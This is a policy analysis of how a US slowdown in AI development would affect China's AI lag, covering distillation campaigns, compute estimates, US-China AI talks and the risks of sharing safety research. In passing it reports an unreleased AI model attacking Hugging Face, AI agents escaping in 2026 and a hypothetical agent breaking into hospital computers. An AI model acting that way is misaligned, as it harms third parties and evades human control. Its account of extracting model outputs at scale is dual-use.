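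Estimates of China's lag also shift whenever a company releases a model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it had shattered the "illusion" that the United States was pulling further ahead. But by November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months.

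Release dates probably understate the American lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. According to the analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average, though the adjustment is a personal estimate. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, said that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased American models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

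### How much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones

A slowdown would use up the lead month for month only if Chinese laboratories kept their present speed. ChinaTalk doubts that they would. It compares them to cyclists who are drafting, or saving energy by riding close behind a leader who blocks the wind. If the leader slows down, a follower who depends on this shelter can draw level but then has to face the wind.

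Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented form of drafting. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Economist article. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from what works. A company that distills the finished model gets some of the benefit without running all the failed attempts.

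Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, if the American companies' accounts are right. Toner (2026) told the Senate about Anthropic's first detailed report, in which three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones in other ways too. They can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and buy training data and practice environments for AI agents months later at a much lower price. Some learn from published research or gossip, and spies may steal what isn't available that way. Sometimes just knowing what is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2,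 a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

ChinaTalk takes its main estimate of the effect from IFP:

- The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
- Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give a lead of about 13 months.
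- Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what the tests show. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. IFP's August report puts the compute advantage at only tenfold and the lead at eight months, and says that countering distillation could add about seven more. It attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", which is not a neutral source. The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that, without distillation, a tenfold advantage would give a 15-month lead and a 16-fold advantage only a 13-month one.

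In the Economist article, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate isn't fully independent support, since ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his centre as affiliated with IFP.

Other researchers convert a compute advantage into months of lead differently. Astral Codex Ten equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that a fivefold advantage would yield a lead of only three to six months. It also noted that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses.

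The benefit of distillation is also hard to estimate. ChinaTalk says that IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but it is much weaker evidence of what a nearly equal model would gain.

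Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the distillation campaigns in Anthropic's first report as very mixed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that training on a stronger model's answers doesn't always improve a model, and that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of compute.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that China's big technology companies need distillation less than its independent laboratories do, and notes that Anthropic had not yet caught any of the big companies distilling. But according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's later disclosures, in September, included a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, one of the big companies.

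### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose the United States starts with a seven-month lead and slows down enough to lose six months of progress. If China is unaffected, the lead falls to one month. If half the slowdown passes through to China, Chinese laboratories lose three months of progress and the lead falls to four months. The table also shows a slowdown twice as long.

| Share of the slowdown that passes through to China | Lead after losing 6 months | Lead after losing 12 months |
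|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | China is 5 months ahead |
| Half | 4 months | 1 month |
| All | 7 months | 7 months |

The top row is the hawks' assumption, and the bottom row describes an agreement on speed that China keeps. A unilateral slowdown probably falls somewhere between them.

IFP's estimate, as ChinaTalk reports it, is one possible basis for the middle row. Suppose drafting always lets China make up half of the lead that compute alone would give the United States. A six-month slowdown would cut that underlying lead from 13 months to 7 and the actual lead from 6.5 to 3.5, so the United States would lose three months instead of six. But drafting might instead let China make up a fixed 6.5 months as long as there is a better model to copy. The actual lead would then fall to half a month, almost as far as hawks fear.

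Even in the second case, China would find it harder to overtake than to catch up. A laboratory can draw level with a rival by copying it but can't get ahead that way, so Chinese companies would take the lead only after the slowdown had used up the whole 13 months. Some of these companies recognize this limit. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, reported in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap but that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the original.

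A hawk can accept all this and still object. For someone who thinks close races make companies reckless, it would be bad enough if China only drew level. An American slowdown would also take time to slow China, because Chinese laboratories could spend the first months learning from American models that were already public. A short slowdown might therefore shrink the American lead by nearly as much as the top row suggests. And if Chinese companies gained less from copying, they would have more reason to do original research.

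It is also unclear how much of its lead the United States needs to keep. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. None seemed to have a clear answer.

### Limits on compute and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down: restricting inputs to AI development, such as compute or automated research, and holding finished models back for longer.

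It concludes that restrictions on inputs would eliminate much of the lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a large cut in compute reduces progress by a smaller proportion. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. American laboratories that gave up half their compute would keep an underlying lead of just under ten months, and those that gave up three-quarters would keep 6.5 months. This calculation is rough. Drafting would also reduce the actual lead further, and if it were worth a fixed 6.5 months, a cut of three-quarters would leave no lead.

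Delaying releases looks safer for the American lead than slowing development. If American companies kept developing models but tested each one for an extra six months before release, Chinese laboratories would have to distil older models. If following American companies closely saves these laboratories about six months, they might lose about as much as the delay appears to give them. ChinaTalk thinks the gap between the best models each side has developed, including unreleased ones, would probably hold and might widen. The gap between products on sale would narrow, and American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk expects that not all of this revenue would go to Chinese companies.

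Delaying releases would do little about dangers inside the laboratories. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. IFP also warns that a growing gap between companies' internal models and public ones could concentrate power in a few firms. Delayed releases protect the American lead mostly because they don't slow development, but development is what worries people who fear losing control.

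ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. If that is right, it weakens both the hawks' case against acting first and the claim that safety must wait for a treaty.

### Chips, algorithms and defences against distillation

All these figures assume that China's chip supply doesn't change much during the slowdown. Chinese executives describe chips as their main constraint. Allen, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

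Smuggling, rental and licensed sales of chips have weakened that constraint. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. It also blames lax enforcement against front companies that order chips abroad. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Under the same rough calculation, a fourfold increase in Chinese compute would narrow the American lead as much as cutting American compute by three quarters. If American companies bought fewer chips during a slowdown, some of the unsold chips could end up in data centres that Chinese companies rent. A slowdown is therefore much riskier if such routes to chips stay open. Washington began closing some of them in November 2026, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

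Better algorithms could also let Chinese laboratories make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek has produced important efficiency gains, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by The Economist's count. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. But the study of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 found that much useful research needs very little compute. Chinese researchers could continue that work whatever American companies did, so algorithmic progress is a good reason to doubt that an American slowdown would slow China by the same amount.

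American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and notes that when a model writes code on a customer's computer, its actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation has become a mainstream industrial practice with official encouragement.

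If the defences worked, Chinese progress would depend less on American models, so each month of an American slowdown would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. But the lead would be longer to begin with. If it grew to 13 months and a six-month American slowdown didn't slow China at all, seven months would remain, slightly more than the United States has now. This is the best case, because distillation isn't the only form of drafting.

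### Small leads and automated research

If recursive self-improvement made AI research five times faster than it is today, a one-month lead would equal five months of progress at today's rate, and a one-month pause would lose the same amount.

Nobody knows whether progress is about to speed up in this way. IFP notes that capabilities have improved faster since the recent Mythos models in Anthropic's own tests, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Chinese companies are also trying to automate research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that MiniMax says M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training.

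The hawks' argument is strongest against a unilateral American limit on automated research. Chinese laboratories that automated their own research could replace some of what they now copy, so an American slowdown would slow them less. They would still need chips to run the experiments, and the United States would still have more. But that advantage would matter less if American companies were barred from using their chips for the work that produces the fastest progress.

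A long lead wouldn't necessarily protect the United States. IFP says that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. If China stole an American model that could fully automate AI research, it could use that model to train its own, and most of the American lead could disappear whether or not the United States had slowed down.

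## Whether the talks themselves help China

Some hawks think that Washington can lose by talking to Beijing even if it never agrees to slow down. They make three separate claims:

- **Stalling:** Beijing keeps talks going without committing to anything, and uses the time to catch up.
- **Chips for safety:** Beijing discusses safety only to get looser export controls in return.
- **Leakage:** Exchanges on safety pass useful technology to Chinese laboratories.

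The official meetings since 2024 provide evidence about stalling and chips, but little about leakage, because the two governments have hardly begun to exchange technical knowledge. The claim about leakage therefore depends on what they might share in future.

### The meetings from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

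The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Geneva meeting is more positive but doesn't contradict this. It called the discussion professional and constructive, and said the Chinese side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. It also listed officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, whereas McGuire's account suggests that the delegation was made up only of diplomats. The meeting produced no joint statement.

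In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the two governments' published summaries cover only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves room for AI in related systems such as early warning. The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing new. China had made no such promise, and an American official had publicly urged it to make one in May 2024.

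Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. American officials began to explore an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

After that summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. Keeping models from nonstate actors would require more of China than of the United States, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. As of July, the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026).

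At the Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and hold regular talks. According to the Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the dialogue will cover the risks and benefits of AI and meet next in November. The American fact sheet describes it similarly. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent had pressed for the channel in meetings before the summit, and that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

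Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text that the Treasury released, reports that he expected the two sides to do three things:

- exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release;
- keep human judgement in command of the technology;
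- establish a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents.

He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, which does not appear in any written statement.

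The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing that understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. An army could follow the second version while letting drones choose their own targets in a small raid. A commander who approved every AI recommendation would also count as "involved", and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

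### Whether Beijing is stalling

Stalling helps China only if the United States waits for the talks to finish before acting, for example by postponing an export rule. But none of these meetings required American companies to slow down or the government to leave export controls unchanged. American laboratories kept training models throughout, and Washington tightened controls more than once.

Beijing was only partly responsible for the longest delay, the two years between the Geneva meeting and the Beijing summit. The Trump administration was in office for most of that time and, by Sullivan's account, was not interested in talks. Even in May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

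People who know the Geneva talks disagree about why the Chinese side showed so little interest in safety. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Scott Kennedy, who advises the same think tank as Mehta, says Beijing sees several races and cares most about using AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy. Remler, who took part in the talks as a State Department official, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He says China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it has chosen a different goal.

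If Sullivan is right, Mythos and the escapes of AI agents in 2026 should have made Chinese officials more serious about safety talks. The hawks expect the officials to keep attending meetings and commit to nothing that matters. China has since accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, which is more than it accepted in Geneva. But it gave up so little by accepting them that a government that was only stalling would probably have done the same.

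The work needed to make the channel useful would be a better test of the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other, and hire technical staff to handle the reports. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, his colleague at Brookings, would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks and send any warning about nuclear command systems quickly to both leaders.

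If Beijing refused to discuss a threshold, or agreed to one and then reported nothing after an accident that became public, the hawks' case would be much stronger. But Washington could also cause delay. All three of China's AI regulations already require some form of incident reporting, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American research institute. Trump's dislike of regulation might make it harder to impose a similar duty on American companies.

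Hawks also argue from history. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind the United States and uses this to win a handicap or other concessions. The newspaper's two examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks with China on hacking. It reports that Washington now believes both agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. In an AI agreement, a handicap might be a higher limit on training runs for Chinese companies than for American ones. Beijing could well ask for that if the two sides negotiated limits, which they have not yet done.

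### Whether safety talks have bought chips

The table compares what each side conceded at the five meetings with American decisions on chips around the same time.

| Meeting | The United States conceded | China conceded | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Controls stayed in place |
| Lima, November 2024 | Nothing new | Its first pledge on human control of nuclear weapons | Tighter controls about two weeks later |
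| Beijing, May 2026 | A return to talks it had dropped | A return to talks | Licensed sales of one advanced chip, allowed since December 2025 |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel | The same | No known change tied to the AI talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An unwritten understanding on military decisions | The same | Tighter controls three days earlier |

In December 2024, soon after the Lima pledge, the Biden administration restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted about 140 more entities, most of them Chinese. The pledge did not bring the relief from export controls that Beijing may have hoped for.

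The clearest evidence against a trade of safety for chips came just before Shenzhen. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, helped tighten these controls: it directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still asked for more communication on AI safety three days later. If he had required chips in exchange for talking, he could have refused to discuss AI safety.

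That episode may not be typical. Any favour to China on chips would have been politically awkward that week, and Washington might act differently in a quieter month.

Washington has relaxed some chip controls, but not in exchange for talks on safety. China's control of minerals has given it more leverage over these controls than anything it has said about AI safety. The two governments had no AI dialogue when Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best type of AI chip. Earlier that year, American officials had said that permission to sell a weaker Nvidia chip was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed.

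Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that he expected no change in this policy. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips.

The hawks still have reason to worry, because the same leaders discuss trade and AI at the same summits, and Bessent is the main American negotiator on both. By September the presidents had extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The original 2025 truce covered export controls as well as tariffs. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China suspended new limits on rare earths.

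An administration that wants friendly summits may also hold back new controls without any explicit deal. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had told its export control staff to avoid tough measures against China during trade talks. A safety dialogue gives both governments another reason to keep relations smooth, and its effect on rules that were never written would be hard to measure. The November rule shows that this pressure has limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, weeks before the truce expires. If Washington weakened the new rule then, the hawks' suspicion would look better founded, although trade might again be the cause.

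### How safety research can leak capability

When the administration announced the talks in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel with China was likely to "involve intellectual property theft". China could also benefit without stealing anything, because some safety techniques are dual use, meaning that they also make AI systems more capable.

RAND's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers from a model and mark which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score better. The model learns to refuse requests for weapons instructions if raters penalise such answers, and it becomes a better product if they reward clear and useful ones. RAND points out that the same method can teach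 a model to support freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology.

This example illustrates dual use well, but it is weak evidence that new talks would leak anything, because American companies published the method years ago and Chinese laboratories already use it. The risk is that talks would reveal techniques that are still private.

RAND describes two less direct ways talks could help China. Developers can turn a test of dangerous abilities into training material. Safety research can also lead to unexpected discoveries. Research into the inner workings of models, done mainly to find out whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese companies, which are short of chips.

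The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War over permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The locks do not make a bomb more powerful, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Methods for training AI with human feedback are harder to share safely because they change the model itself. The closest equivalents in AI are probably measures outside the model, such as secure storage for its files.

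American officials decided against sharing the technology for locking nuclear weapons with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness. RAND applies the same reasoning to China. More reliable AI would be easier to use in weapons and critical infrastructure, so China might become a stronger rival, or might trust systems that were safer than before but still not safe enough. This worry applies to any effective help, including purely procedural help.

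One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a delay of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. A hawk who values every month of the American lead will find that persuasive, but also has reason to want Chinese systems to be safe sooner, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans. Whether to share a technique depends on how much it improves safety compared with how much capability it adds, which varies by technique.

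### Which areas are safest to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to make these distinctions. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who has warned about catastrophic risk, and researchers at RAND. They identify four ways in which joint safety work could harm a country:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, which a country might not want if it hoped to be the only one to benefit.
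- It could help the rival more than the country itself.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of work.

| Area | What the two sides would work on | Main risks | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
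| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance; exposure of details about chips and security | Develop the tools openly and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols | Shared procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an incident | One side shapes the standards to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
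| Infrastructure | Software and computing facilities for safety research | Use for more capable or harmful systems; hidden backdoors | Choose narrow tools, such as software that runs tests |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Leaked methods for getting the best performance from a model; secrets about cyberweapons | Test less sensitive things, such as false or biased answers |

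Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols. Verification usually confirms a claim the developer has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about the model. For example, an inspector can check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset without the broad access needed to find out what data went into it. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar principle by letting observation flights carry only certified sensors whose resolution the members had agreed in advance.

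Protocols carry little risk of leakage because they record existing knowledge. Governments could agree that companies must test models for dangerous abilities before release and report certain failures, without revealing how either side runs its tests. Bucknall and colleagues warn that countries and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries. They cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted and Beijing then enforced on foreign companies in China, but they consider such abuse the exception.

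Evaluations are harder to share because a good test often includes ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the same idea into some of their products. Joint testing could also require each side to give the other privileged access to its models. Sharing infrastructure is risky because the same chips and software can serve safety research or weapons research.

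These judgements rest on reasoning and precedent, not on measurements of what past cooperation leaked. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that governments should avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. They also compare only risks, so a project they consider safe could still be useless. However, verification research has an obvious benefit in this dispute, since hawks oppose an agreement partly because they think nobody could check it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests. That work helped the two countries make progress on arms control while they were still rivals.

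Bessent's agenda falls partly in the riskier half of the table. "Best practices" for testing models could mean a shared procedure, such as when to test and who should see the results, or the tests themselves, which would be much riskier to share. The incident channel raises a similar but smaller problem. A warning that an agent has broken into a hospital's computers doesn't reveal how the model was trained, but a full account of the break-in could describe a weakness others could exploit.

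RAND similarly recommends that the two countries avoid technical research and discuss topics such as incident reports, risk management and "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour in a model that both would treat as a serious warning. Bucknall and colleagues would also include technical work on verification.

Official talks would add to an already large flow of knowledge between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Much of this work appears in public journals. The valuable secrets are mostly inside companies, which can refuse to share them. In 2026, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's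 request for access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

### What Washington could learn, and what it could refuse to discuss

Talks can also give the United States information about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control officer at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow quotes her as saying that without it, the United States would lose a chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

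Her argument should appeal to hawks, since it treats talks as a way to compete. American officials may also gain more from exchanging basic facts, because American companies publish much more about their safety tests than Chinese ones do. But China would learn about the United States in the same meetings, and either side could mislead the other. Chinese officials would have reason to say less if they believed the Americans had come mainly to look for weaknesses. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests a more modest exchange, in which each government explains how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. This could show whether Chinese officials now take loss of control more seriously than they did in Geneva, though it would not give Washington a detailed picture of Chinese laboratories.

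Washington can also refuse to negotiate on export controls. Chinese delegates can still raise the subject, but that does the United States no harm unless American officials respond with a concession, and after Geneva they did not. Refusing is easier if the officials who run the AI dialogue have no authority to offer chips, which is difficult to arrange while Bessent handles both trade and AI. Still, he doesn't seem to regard the talks as a substitute for competition. In June, a month after he announced them, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

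McGuire accepts talks on these terms. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them, VOA reports. He therefore disagrees with the advocates mainly about how much talks can achieve. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones, but McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can manage while China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

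## Building a lead before negotiating

If Beijing won't accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up, Washington could try to end that belief. Hawks who favour this approach would first widen the American lead, then either bargain with China or set terms for it. They have described the plan in several ways since 2024, and they disagree about whether it is meant to produce an agreement with China.

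### From Aschenbrenner to McGuire

Aschenbrenner set out the sequence of building a lead and then negotiating in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good, so a country that cheated on a treaty might gain a permanent lead. He contrasted this with the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that cheating by building more would have gained little.

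He therefore wanted a lead of about two years. The United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to check that its new systems were safe. Once it was clear that the Americans would win, they would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return would get a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits.

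In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. The coalition's worst adversaries would end up isolated, and would do best to "give up competing with democracies" and take the same bargain as everyone else. Corr (2025) quotes Amodei's description of this plan with approval in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*.

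Aschenbrenner would offer to leave the Communist Party alone, while Amodei's coalition would promote democracy. Corr expects AI to help Chinese citizens get around censorship and build a movement for democratic reform. He admires the plan, but if he is right, Beijing might refuse the bargain because the Party would be accepting benefits that could end its rule.

By June 2026, Amodei had softened the terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, which the present Chinese government is unlikely to do. The essay proposes no separate deal with Beijing. If some regimes stayed out, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology*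 had made a possible exception to Amodei's doubts about treaties for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. In his later essays on pacing, he calls for coordination with Beijing.

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. Democracies write the rules for AI, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad.

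In the first scenario, the American lead might help bring about an agreement with China, but it is worth having even without one. The paper calls an overwhelming American advantage a powerful deterrent to aggression. It doesn't consider a 2028 scenario in which China responds to falling behind by attacking American data centres, or one in which the two countries agree on limits while their AI capabilities are still close.

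McGuire gives an agreement a more central role than the others do. Before the Beijing summit, he wrote that Trump should use the meeting to create the conditions for a later safety deal rather than try to reach one there.

### McGuire's three options

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's unwillingness to negotiate in good faith:

- **Concessions:** Washington loosens export controls, lets China catch up, and hopes that it keeps an agreement and doesn't use its new abilities against the United States.
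- **Maximum pressure:** Washington closes every loophole in the controls and widens the gap as far as it can, while keeping a narrow dialogue open.
- **Waiting:** Washington leaves its policy as it is until an AI disaster frightens Beijing into cooperating.

He thinks it is too risky to make concessions and count on China's goodwill, or to wait for a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's priorities. Another reason he favors pressure is that a larger lead would protect the United States even if no agreement followed.

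The list omits a limit on both countries that leaves the export controls in force, which several cooperation advocates want. Even if sending China more chips would be reckless, it does not follow that offering a mutual limit would be.

McGuire's case for maximum pressure depends on four steps:

1. Tighter controls widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
2. Chinese leaders see a wide and growing gap, and come to regard American AI as a profound danger to their country.
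3. They accept limits on their own AI in order to get at least modest limits on America's.
4. They comply, because they fear that superior American models would expose any cheating and that Washington would retaliate.

Even if each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

### Whether tighter controls would widen the lead

Good evidence supports the first step. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports tighter controls, took these figures from the Institute for Progress. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. If so, better enforcement could make a large difference.

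The institute's other figures imply that each doubling of the compute advantage adds about 3.25 months of lead. Ten more months would take about three doublings, raising the American advantage from about tenfold to more than 80-fold, which is possible if China has to rely almost entirely on chips it makes itself. Sixteen more months would take about five doublings, or a roughly 300-fold advantage, which is more than the gap in chip production. A 24-month lead would therefore probably also require ending most distillation.

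Building a lead would also take time, because a lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month each month, even if the other side makes no progress. The table starts from a lead of eight months.

| China's speed compared with America's | Time until the lead is 18 months | Time until the lead is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 10 months | 16 months |
| Half as fast | 20 months | 32 months |
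| Three-quarters as fast | 40 months | 64 months |

If controls halved the speed of China's AI progress from December 2026, the lead would reach 18 months in August 2028. Anthropic expects that by around then AI will have transformed the world's economies and armies, or will be about to. The lead might therefore come too late to shape an agreement about the most dangerous systems.

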